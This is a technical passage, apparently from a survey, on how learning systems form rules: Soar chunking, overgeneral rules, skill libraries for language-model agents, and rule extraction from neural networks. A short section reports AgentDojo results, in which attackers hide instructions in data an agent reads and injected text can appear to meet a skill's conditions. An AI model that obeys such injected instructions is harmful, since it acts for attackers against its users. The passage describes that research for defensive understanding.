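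When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a subgoal of resolving it. Soar works on the subgoal in a substate, a separate workspace where it can use all its usual mechanisms and may run into further impasses. The subgoal ends when Soar adds something to the original situation that resolves the impasse. This addition is called the result, and Soar builds a new rule from it.

Suppose that the refund agent is a Soar program. A customer wants a refund for an 80-euro purchase that arrived by post 12 days ago. The agent could approve or refuse, and it has no preference that compares the two, so it reaches an impasse. Four rules fire in the substate:

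```
A: IF amount < 100                  THEN note "price fine"
B: IF days ≤ 30                     THEN note "in time"
C: IF "price fine" AND "in time"    THEN prefer approving to refusing
D: IF the order went by post        THEN note "posted order"
```

The result is the preference for approving. Soar traces it back to rule C, which matched the notes "price fine" and "in time". Both notes exist only in the substate, so Soar continues to the rules that wrote them. Rule A matched the amount, and rule B matched the number of days. Both facts existed before the impasse, so Soar stops tracing there and makes them the conditions of the chunk. Rule D also fired, but nothing that led to the result used its note, so the delivery method does not become a condition. Soar then replaces the names of this particular request and customer with variables and adds the chunk to its rules. The next time a request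 meets the conditions, the chunk fires and no impasse arises.

If the agent had refused because some rule tested for the word "lawyer", the trace would have led back to that word and the chunk would contain it. A chunk has an advantage over a rule fitted to records because its conditions come from the computation that produced the decision. They therefore include what that computation used, even if the shop would never have thought of it.

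Leaving out unused facts makes a rule somewhat more general. *Varieties of learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) reports that in games such as noughts and crosses, Soar learned rules that carried over to mirror images of a position, without being told about symmetry. The paper also describes a version of Soar that configured computers for customers. Chunks formed early in a task shortened the rest of that task by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6, depending on how much the program already knew about which steps to try. When it repeated a task, the solution was 20 to 200 times shorter. Chunks from one task helped little with a different one. These figures measure the length of solutions, and an agent with shorter solutions can still be slower if its chunks take a long time to match.

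### How the two methods correspond

Rosenbloom and Laird (1986), in *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, call chunking "similar to but not the same as" the method of Mitchell and colleagues, which other researchers had developed independently. The four inputs correspond roughly as follows.

| Input | Cup example | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Goal concept | A liftable, stable, open vessel | A result that resolves the impasse |
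| Training example | Edgar's cup | The situation in which the impasse arose |
| Domain theory | Three rules about handles, bottoms and concavities | The rules and operators that Soar uses in the substate |
| Operationality criterion | Structural features only | Only facts that existed before the impasse |

A person has to give the cup learner its goal concept, while Soar gets a learning task from every subgoal it solves. Mitchell and colleagues cite Soar as one of the few systems that set their own learning tasks, and they list the origin of the inputs as an open question.

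The methods also generalized differently. The cup learner works backwards through the general rules behind its proof. Chunking originally worked from the particular facts that those rules had matched, and so, as Kim and Rosenbloom (1996), in *Learning Efficient Rules by Maintaining the Explanation Structure*, point out, its rules could be too specific. In the refund example, the original method would have produced this chunk:

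IF amount = 80 AND days = 12 THEN prefer approving to refusing.

The chunk is correct, but the shop would need a separate one for every combination of price and date. Kim and Rosenbloom used a version of Soar that worked backwards through the general rules, much like the cup learner.

### From 1,263 rules to 8

Soar's current algorithm, explanation-based behavior summarization, also uses the general rules. Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the manual, explains that each time a rule fires, Soar now records the values it matched together with the rule's own variables and any limits on them. For the refund request, the record contains the number 80 and the test "less than 100" that it passed. The new chunk can therefore say:

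IF amount < 100 AND days ≤ 30 THEN prefer approving to refusing.

Soar also has to work out which variables in different rules refer to the same thing. It links two variables when one rule writes a value and another reads it, but not when two rules merely happen to match the same number. Suppose a customer paid 30 euros and asks for a refund after 30 days. A learner that gave equal numbers the same variable would conclude that the price in euros must equal the number of days. Soar avoids this mistake because no rule connects the two numbers. When a rule requires one specific value, Soar keeps that value in the chunk instead of replacing it with a variable.

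The manual illustrates the effect with an agent that does arithmetic. The agent learned 1,263 rules with version 9.4 of Soar and 8 with version 9.6. One of the old rules, for a subtraction that needs borrowing, applies only if the current column has a 0 above a 7 and the top digits of the next two columns are 0 and 5. Its replacement requires the top digit to be smaller than the bottom one, the next top digit to be less than 1 and the one after that to be at least 1. The new rule covers every subtraction that needs this kind of borrowing, and a reader can see that it is about borrowing, which is hard to tell from the old rule. These figures come from a single agent in an unusually orderly domain, so they don't show how much other agents would gain.

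The new algorithm sometimes still has to use exact values. In an example from the manual, one rule adds two numbers and another tests whether the total is below 5. Soar's rule language can't express "the sum of these two is below 5" as a condition, so the chunk requires those exact two numbers. The same limit would apply to the condition on the box and the end table, that volume times density is less than 5. A learner's ability to generalize therefore depends partly on the language it has to write its rules in.

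### Soar's test of correctness

According to the Soar manual, a chunk is correct if it produces exactly the results that the original problem solving would have produced. The manual's test is to stop the chunk from firing. The agent should then reach the impasse again, repeat the reasoning in the substate, and get the same result.

To pass the test, a chunk must match both the original reasoning and its result in every situation where the chunk applies, however rare, so high fidelity on a sample is not enough. The chunk about 100 euros and 30 days would pass for the constructed Soar agent, but a chunk that approved all posted orders would fail on the first one that was 40 days old. That chunk would also be overgeneral, Soar's term for a chunk that applies in situations where the original reasoning would never have occurred. Every overgeneral chunk is incorrect, but a chunk can be incorrect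 in other ways, such as by producing two results where the original reasoning produced one.

The test measures whether a chunk agrees with the agent, not whether the result is right. If rule B wrongly allowed 40 days, a chunk that passes the test would allow 40 days too. A shop that wants to run a chunk in place of the agent therefore still has to compare the chunk with the terms.

Soar keeps the old rules when it adds a chunk, so the test can be run. The manual presents the test as a definition, though, and Soar does not rerun the reasoning for every chunk it learns. Soar's filters reject chunks from some kinds of reasoning known to cause errors, but the developers have not written a filter for every kind they have identified. Chunking is off by default.

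### When the subgoal is a call to a language model

Now suppose the shop deletes rules A to D and has the agent query a language model whenever it reaches an impasse. The agent puts the request, the order and the refund policy into a prompt. The model outputs "approve", and a simple rule turns this output into a preference.

Soar can trace the preference back to the reply, but no further. The model received several hundred words, and nothing in its reply records which of them it depended on. The amount and the date may have decided the matter, or the customer's polite tone may have. The learner then has only poor choices of conditions:

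- If the condition is that the model replied "approve", the agent has to call the model every time, so the chunk saves nothing.
- If the condition is the entire prompt, the chunk applies only when exactly the same request comes in again.
- If the learner selects a few facts from the prompt, it is guessing, and the chunk may approve refunds that the model would have refused.

Two milder forms of this problem already occur in Soar. When an agent looks something up in its long-term memory, the memory may return whichever item is most active. According to the manual, the learner has no access to the reasons for the recall, so a chunk that relies on it may be wrong when a different item is the most active. Soar also does not keep a chunk if the agent chose one of its steps at random, since another run could have ended differently. A call to a language model is as opaque as a recall, and the reply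 usually involves random sampling too. Soar should therefore learn no chunk from such a subgoal, by the standard it applies to its own random choices. Making the model always give the same reply to the same prompt would remove the randomness, but the learner would still lack the premises behind the reply.

The shop can still use a weaker form of the correctness test. It can suppress a proposed rule, call the model several times on the same request, and see how often the model gives the rule's answer. This only checks rules that somebody has already proposed. To find out which facts matter, the shop would have to change them one at a time and call the model again, as in the experiment with the 80-euro order marked as sent by courier. In Soar, a single run supplies this information with almost no extra computation. The shop could also ask the model for its reasons, but those may not be the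 reasons that produced the reply.

### What researchers have built

Researchers who combine cognitive architectures with language models have mostly avoided the problem by using the model as a source of knowledge and leaving the reasoning to the architecture. James Kirk, Robert Wray and John Laird have built Soar agents that query a language model about how to do an unfamiliar task, such as tidying a kitchen. The agent requests several answers, checks which ones it can interpret and carry out in its surroundings, and uses one of those. In 2024, Feiyu Zhu and Reid Simmons went further and had a language model write the if-then rules for a simulated robot that does kitchen tasks. The robot's architecture tests and revises the rules as it uses them. This robot was more efficient than an agent that relied on a language model throughout.

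In both designs, rules determine what the agent does once the model has answered, so a reader can trace a decision back to a statement or rule from the model. Nobody knows why the model produced that statement, but this matters less than in the refund example, because the agent can check a statement such as "dirty plates go in the dishwasher" against its surroundings before acting on it. A rule written by a model is also readable from the start, so it doesn't have to be extracted. But the rule describes the new agent that runs it, and may not match what the model would do if it made the decisions itself.

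The Soar manual describes a similar arrangement for agents that learn from human instructions. A chunk that required the instruction to be present would be useless, because somebody would have to repeat the instruction every time. The agent can instead store the instruction in its long-term memory and recall it inside the substate, where Soar doesn't count it as a condition. The chunk may then leave out too much, so the manual recommends that the rules in the substate also check the facts in the original situation that correspond to the instruction. For example, if the instruction is to refund purchases under 100 euros, a rule has to compare the customer's actual amount with that limit. An agent could treat a model's general advice the same way, but if the model only answers "approve", there are no corresponding facts for a rule to check.

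No language agent seems to recognise what kind of impasse it has reached, work on it in an isolated substate, and compile the solution into a rule, or chunk. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with eight families of software for running language agents and 42 more specialized systems, collected up to 26 July 2026. This cycle is one of five combinations of mechanisms that they found in the older architectures but not in the newer systems.

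Fan and Lan counted a combination as missing only if each of its parts already existed in some modern system. They dropped a sixth candidate, which concerned choosing, checking and repairing skills, when they found that a system called GraSP already did all of this. They don't claim that their search was complete, and no second person had independently repeated their classification, so they may have overlooked a system that has the full cycle. They also don't assume that adding the full cycle would make language agents better, and they propose experiments to find out. Such experiments would also have to deal with the missing premises, because an agent can detect an impasse and open a substate without information about how its language model works, but it can't compile the solution without identifying the facts the solution depended on.

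## Rules that apply too widely

A learner that overlooks one of the facts a solution depended on will form a rule that applies too widely. This can happen in Soar, even though Soar records every rule that fires on the way to a result, which should help it avoid the problem. John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell wrote a paper about overgeneralization in Soar in 1986, and the current Soar manual still lists several ways it can happen.

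### Too wide, too narrow or otherwise wrong

In the made-up refund shop, the rule "approve every posted order" is overgeneral, because it also applies where the agent's original reasoning would not have led to a refund. "Approve refunds of exactly 80 euros after exactly 12 days" is overspecific, because it misses situations that the same reasoning would have covered. The overspecific rule only makes the agent do extra reasoning, while the overgeneral one leads it to refund people who aren't eligible.

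An incorrect rule need not be overgeneral, since it can apply in exactly the right situations and still give a different result from the original reasoning. Suppose that the shop's agent sends a 10-euro voucher when an order contains damaged goods. In the substate, the workspace where Soar resolves an impasse, one rule looks for damaged items and writes the note "damaged goods". Another rule sends a voucher if it finds the note. A parcel arrives with two broken cups, so the first rule matches twice, but both matches write the same note and the agent sends one voucher. Soar traces the voucher back through the note and learns this chunk:

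IF the order contains a damaged item THEN send a voucher.

The chunk matches once for each cup, so the next customer with two broken cups gets two vouchers. Someone who checked only the conditions under which the chunk applies would find nothing wrong with it. The manual calls this error disjunctive context conflation. A programmer can prevent it by having the agent write the note in the original situation instead of the substate, so that the chunk that sends the voucher depends on the single note.

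### What a chunk can leave out

An overgeneral chunk usually lacks a condition. The manual describes several ways a condition can be left out, and each could happen at the refund shop.

Suppose the agent can pay a refund to the customer's card or as store credit. One rule creates a preference for store credit if the card has expired, and another issues the credit once the agent has chosen it. By default, Soar doesn't trace the result back through the preference, so the chunk doesn't test whether the card has expired and gives every customer store credit. Programmers sometimes put tests needed for a correct result in the preferences, although Soar's designers traditionally assumed that preferences only made the search faster and that all such tests would be in other rules. Soar does trace rules that strictly require or prohibit an action. A setting extends this to weaker preferences, but it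 is off by default, partly because it slows the agent down.

A chunk can also lose a condition when the reasoning depends on the absence of something. Suppose a rule in the substate writes the note "frequent refunds" for customers with more than three refunds this year, and another rule approves a request if there is no such note. To include this test in the chunk, Soar would have to work out every case in which no rule would write the note. It has no general way to do so and ignores the test, so the chunk also approves a customer with ten refunds. If the note is instead part of the original situation, Soar can make its absence a condition.

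Some results depend on the agent having run out of options. The refund agent might check every warehouse for a replacement and pay only when no warehouses are left to check. An easy way to program this is to have the agent pay when it reaches a new impasse because it has nothing more to do. But the impasse is not a fact about the order, so a chunk based on it alone would have no conditions. Soar rejects such a chunk, but the decision to pay remains in working memory, and any later chunk that builds on that decision will leave out the search of the warehouses.

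Random choices cause a different problem. If the agent chooses between an apology and a voucher at random, adding conditions to the chunk would not make it correct.

A chunk leaves out facts that the agent recalled from long-term memory inside the substate, such as a 30-day limit on returns. If the shop later changes the stored limit to 14 days, the chunk may still approve requests up to day 30. The agent can avoid this by recalling the fact in the original situation, although the reasons for the recall remain hidden.

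### What Soar allows, and what language agents may have in common with it

By default, Soar keeps many of these chunks. The manual is not about language models, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference by analogy.

| Missing from the chunk | What Soar does by default | Possible counterpart in a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agent preferred an action | Keeps the chunk | The trace shows which tool the model called, but not why it passed over the others |
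| The absence of a note | Keeps the chunk | A run went well because no fraud warning came up, and the skill based on it never mentions warnings |
| The exhaustion of all options | Discards the chunk if it has no conditions, or if the programmer has marked the test | A skill keeps the conclusion "no replacement available" but drops the search |
| A random choice | Unclear, because the documentation conflicts | One sampled reply becomes the standard procedure |
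| Why memory returned a fact | Keeps the chunk | The reply depended on a retrieved document or an earlier conversation that is missing from the trace |

Soar's documentation is inconsistent about chunks that depend on random choices. According to the manual, Soar discards them. But the reference page for the *chunk* command lists this filter as not yet enabled and states that Soar currently allows such chunks. Both documents also describe the filter for absent notes as the only one available in version 9.6.0. A developer would have to test the installed version to find out whether it discards chunks based on random choices. In some agents, tests for absent notes are so common that switching on the filter for them would stop Soar from learning any rules.

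The analogy is closest for random choices, since a language model also samples its replies. It is weaker for absent notes. Soar records that a rule tested for the note and can warn the programmer, but with a language model, nobody can tell from a successful run whether a fraud warning would have changed anything.

### The masking effect

An overgeneral rule can do harm even if the agent completes its task every time. Tambe and Rosenbloom (1993), in *On Masking Effect*, studied a Soar agent in Groundworld, a simulated two-dimensional world with walls. The agent had to reach a destination as quickly as possible while evading a pursuer. When the pursuer came into view, the agent planned a route to a hiding place behind a wall, and Soar stored the plan in learned rules. In a similar situation later, these rules sent the agent to a hiding place farther away than the one it would have found by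 planning again, so it hid successfully but lost time.

The masking effect occurs when a learned rule keeps an agent from finding a better solution that its original knowledge would have produced. Psychologists had observed the same effect in people by the 1940s and called it *Einstellung*.

In a second example, the agent learned a path when it did not know where the pursuer was. Later it needed a similar path, and this time it knew the pursuer's location from an earlier encounter. The learned rule did not include that location, so the agent walked straight into the pursuer and had to hide and plan again.

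Tambe and Rosenbloom treat masking as a form of overgenerality that affects the quality of solutions but not their correctness, because the agent still reaches safety. Under the stricter test in the current Soar manual, the rule is incorrect because the agent would have chosen another path without it. An overseer whose test only counts completed tasks would not detect masking.

Adding exceptions to the rule is difficult because they would have to cover every position from which the pursuer could intercept the agent on the learned path. A long path has many such positions, so finding them all takes a lot of computation, and a rule with so many conditions is slow to match. Repairing the rule only after a failure doesn't work either, because a detour doesn't count as a failure and so wouldn't trigger a repair, while a real failure in Groundworld would mean capture.

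A rough exception takes much less computation. The agent could ignore the learned path whenever it knows anything about the pursuer's position, but then it would also plan again when the pursuer is far away. Tambe and Rosenbloom therefore use the rough exception only to trigger a simulation. The agent simulates the learned plan with the pursuer in its known position, and makes a new plan only if the simulation predicts an interception. This way, it has to check one situation instead of all possible ones.

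On the longest of five routes, planning from scratch took 340 simulation cycles. A simulation that cleared the old plan took 30 cycles, and one that predicted an interception took 11. The simulation thus saves 310 cycles after a false alarm and wastes 11 after a justified one. If *a* is the share of alarms that are justified, it pays off when

11*a* < 310(1 − *a*),

which holds for any *a* below about 97%. The actual alarm was far less accurate than that, and on the shortest route only 28% of its warnings were justified. So the second check was clearly worth having here. It does require a cheap and reliable simulation, which an agent that deals with real customers usually lacks.

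### The skill imitation trap

Many language-model agents store skills taken from successful runs and retrieve those that resemble the current task. But a skill can be relevant without being applicable. At the refund shop, a procedure for refunding broken cups is relevant to a complaint about a cup from a clearance sale, but it doesn't apply if clearance goods can't be refunded.

*When Not to Imitate* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how such skills affect a model's choice of tool. The researchers selected decisions in which the retrieved skill looked similar to the task but called for the wrong tool. Just before the model named a tool, they measured the wrong-tool margin, which is the logit of the highest-scoring wrong tool minus the logit of the best alternative (either the right tool or no call). Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities, so a positive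 margin means that the model favours a wrong tool.

The average margin of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose 47%, from 7.31 with no skills in the prompt to 10.71 with two skills taken from successes. Lin and colleagues call this the skill imitation trap, because the model favours a procedure that worked before without checking that it fits.

The 47% is an increase in the margin by which the model favored the wrong tool, not an increase in errors. Even without the retrieved skills, the average margin of 7.31 made the wrong tool about 1,500 times as likely as the best alternative, so a model with that margin would nearly always choose wrongly.

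The remedy in *When Not to Imitate* is to store each skill together with its boundaries. Besides the goal, the steps and the tools, a skill then contains four further fields:

- conditions under which it applies;
- signs that it would be risky;
- actions to avoid;
- ways to recover from an error.

A language model writes these fields, using failed runs when there are any. At run time, a checker compares each proposed tool call with the boundaries and can block or revise it. If a call fails, another component adds a hint about how to recover.

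Boundaries lowered the margin to 2.26, but some of the drop had nothing to do with their content. When the researchers replaced the boundaries with irrelevant text of the same length, the margin was 6.60, and with additional text about the procedure it was 5.14. Both are below the margin without any skills, so adding other text was enough to undo the trap on this measure. An experiment that left the prompt unchanged gives better evidence that the content matters. When the researchers blocked the model's attention to the boundaries as it chose, the margin rose by 3.45. Blocking attention to the procedure or to random text of the same length had no such effect. But on the larger Qwen3-14B, blocking attention to the boundaries raised the margin by only 0.27.

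The benchmark results are more mixed than the name of the trap suggests. BFCL tests tool calls over several turns, and AppWorld uses everyday tasks in simulated apps. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version of the agent completed.

| Model | BFCL: no skills | Procedures | With boundaries | AppWorld: no skills | Procedures | With boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
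| Qwen3-14B | 39.9 | 37.4 | 42.5 | 33.3 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.5 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 62.5 | 66.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.0 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 35.1 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

Procedures without boundaries lowered the score only for the two smallest models, and only on BFCL. For Qwen3-8B, the loss was two tasks out of 800. On AppWorld, procedures helped every model. Adding boundaries helped in all eight comparisons, though on BFCL the gain for the two largest models was under half a point. Lin and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results don't show whether a model that reasons before it acts would notice by itself that a skill doesn't fit.

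The harm was clearer on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. Procedures raised the share of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 8.0% to 10.0%. Adding only the conditions under which a skill applies raised it further, to 10.5%, while the full set of boundaries lowered it to 5.9%. Lin and colleagues suggest that an injected instruction can appear to meet the conditions for a skill. If so, a rule that states only when to act may give an attacker something to imitate.

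### Skills that fit too few runs

Repeatedly revising a skill on the same few runs can also make it improve on those runs but do worse on later tasks. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this skill overfitting in *SkillBoost*. Such a skill in a sense applies too widely, because the agent follows it on every task even though it contains details that mattered in only a few runs.

Rules that apply too widely can greatly lower a model's score. On tasks from a later version of BFCL that had not been used in the revisions, Qwen-3.6-plus scored 50.7% without a skill. It scored 24.0% with a skill that the method Trace2Skill had distilled from traces, and 31.3% with a skill from another optimization method, SkillOpt. Someone who saw only the results on spreadsheet tasks would have had no reason to expect this, because Trace2Skill raised the same model's score there from 52.5% to 71.5%.

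The effect also depended on the model. Trace2Skill lowered the BFCL scores of both Qwen models in the study but raised those of Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Kimi-k2.6, the last two by only about a point. A skill that has helped one agent therefore needs testing again before another agent uses it.

### Learning from counterexamples

In principle, a single failure is enough to show that a rule is too general, but it doesn't show which condition is missing. *Knowledge-directed Adaptation in Multi-level Agents*, a 1996 paper by Laird, Pearson and Huffman, illustrates this with a Soar agent at a table with a light, a red button and a green button. An instructor tells the agent to push the red button to turn on the light. The agent doesn't know how the button and the light are connected, so it guesses that pushing any button on the same table as a light will turn the light on.

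Later, the agent pushes the green button and nothing happens. It looks for another plan, tries the red button and succeeds. It then compares the two attempts to find out what made the difference. The buttons differ in colour, but the green one is also further to the right, so the agent has to guess whether colour or position matters. If it guesses wrong, it may fail again and have to repeat the process. An instructor can help by saying "Think about color."

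Even the repaired rule omits the real cause, a wire connecting the red button to the light. On another table, the green button might be the one with the wire. The repair has made the rule narrower, but it hasn't necessarily added the right condition. An earlier version of the agent asked its instructor to confirm every such guess before learning from it. The later version skips this check and relies on correcting its mistakes as it acts. That is reasonable for an agent that pushes buttons, but an agent that issues refunds would lose money with each mistake.

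*SkillBoost* uses many cases at once to repair a skill. A language model groups the failed runs by their apparent cause and proposes several edits to the part of the skill responsible. Some edits cover only what the failures confirm, while others extend the correction to similar cases that the agent hasn't met. The method then reruns the task set with each edited skill and accepts an edit only if it fixes more cases than it breaks and the share of broken cases stays below a set limit. With this method, Qwen-3.6-plus scored 53.0% on BFCL, slightly above its score without a skill.

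In one example, a model gave the right flight number but left out the aircraft type printed beside it. The repair was an instruction to copy both parts of an entry. This fixes that case, but it could easily spoil the answer to a question that asks for the flight number alone. The acceptance test would catch the problem only if the task set contained such a question.

### What boundaries cost

An explicit boundary can prevent a mistake, but it can also keep the agent from using a good rule. *When Not to Imitate* contains some evidence of this trade-off. With Qwen3-32B, adding boundaries to procedures lowered the score on BFCL's ordinary tasks from 60.5% to 57.5%, but raised it from 49.0% to 51.0% on tasks where a function the agent needed was missing. The pattern did not hold for the largest model, whose score stayed at 64.0% on ordinary tasks and fell from 53.0% to 51.5% on those with a missing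 function. Each group contains only 200 tasks, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

For a rule that pays out money, a boundary that is too strict is often a less serious mistake than one that is too loose. The agent can pass the excluded cases to its usual reasoning or to a person, but the shop may not get back money that it wrongly pays out. The balance is different in Groundworld, where the agent is better off reaching a mediocre hiding place in time than still planning how to reach a good one. This is another reason Tambe and Rosenbloom prefer a check that the agent can skip in an emergency over exceptions written into the rule.

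### Correcting decisions instead of rules

Soar cannot repair a bad chunk by editing it, because chunking only adds rules. *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (Laird, 1988) describes a version in which neither the learning mechanism nor the agent's reasoning could inspect existing rules. Laird's solution was to correct decisions and leave the rules alone. An abstract for a talk Laird gave that year (AIList Digest, *AIList V6 #4*, 1988) outlines the procedure. The agent deliberately reconsiders a decision that might be wrong. If it finds an error, it makes a better decision, and Soar learns a new chunk that corrects the same decision in future.

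At the refund shop, the old chunk could keep recommending approval for every posted order, while a new chunk rejects approval if more than 30 days have passed. The agent only has to find out which decision was wrong, not which of its rules caused the mistake. A later paper, *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* (Laird, 1990), also used chunking alone, this time to correct and extend the domain theory of a robot arm that moved real blocks with a person's guidance.

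This kind of repair keeps most of the old rule's generality, because the rule still applies wherever no correction does. For the same reason, it doesn't prevent mistakes in situations the agent has not yet reconsidered. It also makes the rules harder to read. An auditor who finds "approve every posted order" in the agent's memory can't tell from that rule alone whether the agent still pays late requests, and would have to look for every later chunk that might overrule it.

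## Extracting rules from neural networks and trained policies

Soar can trace a decision back through the rules that produced it, though its chunks still sometimes leave out a condition. Because a neural network has no such rules to trace, researchers since the late 1980s have developed methods that extract rules from the trained network alone, without a domain theory or an explanation of a solved case.

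### Reading the weights or querying the network

El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction and distinguish the methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit (artificial neuron) and combine them into rules for the whole network. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two, for example by examining the units but producing rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

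A small example from Lal and Mithal's *NN2Rules* (2022) shows how decomposition works. A network predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Let *red* be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and let *large* be 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. After some simplification, the network's two hidden units compute

unit 1 = max(0, 3·*red* + *large* − 3)

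unit 2 = max(0, *red* + *large* − 1)

and the network predicts "ripe" if the two add up to at least 1. For a yellow tomato, both units give 0 whatever its size. For a red one, both are equal to *large*. The network therefore follows this rule:

IF red AND (medium OR big) THEN ripe, ELSE not ripe.

The analyst gets this rule without testing the network on any tomatoes, and it holds for every possible input. But the analyst needs the weights, which many companies keep secret, and the work grows quickly with the size of the network. *NeuroRule* (2017) describes a method from the 1990s that first prunes a network until only 17 links remain. Even then, a unit with seven yes-or-no inputs has 128 possible input patterns. Most of the methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed suit only shallow networks, which have few layers.

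### TREPAN: growing a tree by querying

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical algorithm that needs the network and the training data.

1. TREPAN replaces the correct labels in the training data with the network's answers, and starts with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. It picks the leaf where a further test could improve fidelity the most. It scores each leaf by the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those cases on which tree and network disagree.
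3. It collects at least 1,000 cases that would reach this leaf. If the training data contain too few, it makes up more by drawing a random value for each feature, within the limits set by the tests higher up in the tree. The network labels these cases too.
4. It chooses the test that best separates the network's answers and adds two branches.
5. It queries the network again about each branch. If nearly all the answers are the same, the branch ends in a final leaf. Otherwise the branch joins the queue for step 2.

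TREPAN stops when the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests. An ordinary tree algorithm has few training cases left for choosing the tests near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN can always generate more, because the network can label any input.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four classification tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the training data.

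| Task | Accuracy: network | C4.5 | TREPAN | Fidelity of TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, so learning from the network worked better than learning from the data alone. On the promoter task, the tree disagreed with the network in about one case in seven, and it gave the right answer more often than it gave the network's answer.

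TREPAN's trees were also small. For protein-coding DNA, its tree used 10 tests, while C4.5's used 155. But TREPAN's tests can be more complicated, because it also uses m-of-n tests, which are satisfied when at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. Craven and Shavlik count such a test as *n* symbols. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) instead counts the conditions after the test is written out as plain combinations. By that measure, "at least 5 of these 10" counts as 1,260 conditions, because it expands into 252 combinations of five conditions each.

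In the constructed refund shop's records, price and delivery method always change together. TREPAN draws each value separately, so it would invent some cases where they don't, such as cheap orders sent by courier, without the analyst having to think of them. But it would also invent impossible cases, like the census records with negative capital gains in Burger's experiment.

TREPAN would probably miss the customers who mention a lawyer, even if the analyst included "mentions a lawyer" among the features. In the published experiments, TREPAN stopped splitting a branch once it estimated, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the cases there had the same answer. The agent approves about 199 in 200 eligible customers, so TREPAN would label that branch "approve" and stop splitting it. A stricter setting would find the exception, but it would need more queries and produce a larger tree.

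### Automata from recurrent networks

A decision tree takes a fixed list of features, so it is awkward for text or other sequences. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its internal state, often a list of hundreds of numbers, after each symbol. An automaton also changes state as it reads, so it is a natural form for the rules of such a network.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) builds on L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language, for example whether it is a valid email address. An equivalence query checks whether a complete automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string the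 automaton misclassifies.

L\* treats two beginnings of a string as leading to the same state as long as every ending tried so far gives the same answer after both. A counterexample provides a new ending that gives different answers after two such beginnings, so the automaton gains a state.

When a neural network is the teacher, membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can run the network on every string. Weiss and colleagues handle them by building a second, rough automaton from the network's internal states. This automaton starts with all of those states in one group. The algorithm follows both automata in parallel until they conflict, then runs the network on the strings involved. If the automaton from L\* is wrong, the algorithm has found a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the algorithm splits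 one of its groups of states in two and starts the comparison again.

Every counterexample found in this way is a real disagreement with the network. But if the two automata agree, both may still be wrong about the network. In tests on 54 small, randomly generated languages, the method recovered the network's training language exactly in 36 cases. In one case it settled on a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

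The counterexamples also revealed errors that testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses until it made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within a few seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 tests without an error put the error rate below about 0.15%, but only for strings like those in the test set, which were valid addresses and slightly altered versions of them.

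Another network had learned to recognise balanced parentheses and classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. With each new counterexample, L\* could handle one more level of nesting, up to a depth of eight, while random sampling reached a depth of only two. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

For the email network, the method exposed errors but never produced usable rules. After almost three minutes, it built a 134-state automaton that classified the training strings almost at random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that what the network had learned was too complicated for any small automaton. L\* also requires answers without noise, which makes it hard to use on a model that samples its replies.

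### Agreement per step and per run

An automaton that classifies a string wrongly makes one mistake. When rules choose actions, each action changes the situation in which they have to choose the next one. Suppose a tree agrees with a trained policy on 99% of steps, and each run has 50 steps. If disagreements are independent, the share of runs in which the two agree throughout is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605,

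or about 60%.

Disagreements are rarely independent, and the share of runs that match throughout depends on how they cluster. The average run contains half a disagreement. If no run contains more than one, half of the runs match throughout. If all the disagreements fall in the same few runs, 99% do. An analyst who has complete runs should therefore count the matching ones instead of calculating their number from the agreement per step.

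This calculation also assumes that the tree still agrees 99% of the time after its first mistake. Suppose the refund agent always checks eligibility at its third step, but a tree fitted to its traces sometimes skips this check. The tree then has to choose a fourth step without an eligibility result, a situation that never occurs in the traces. In the worst case, it chooses wrongly at every later step. With a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step, it would then make an average of 11 wrong choices in 50 steps, instead of 0.5. For small error rates, this total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

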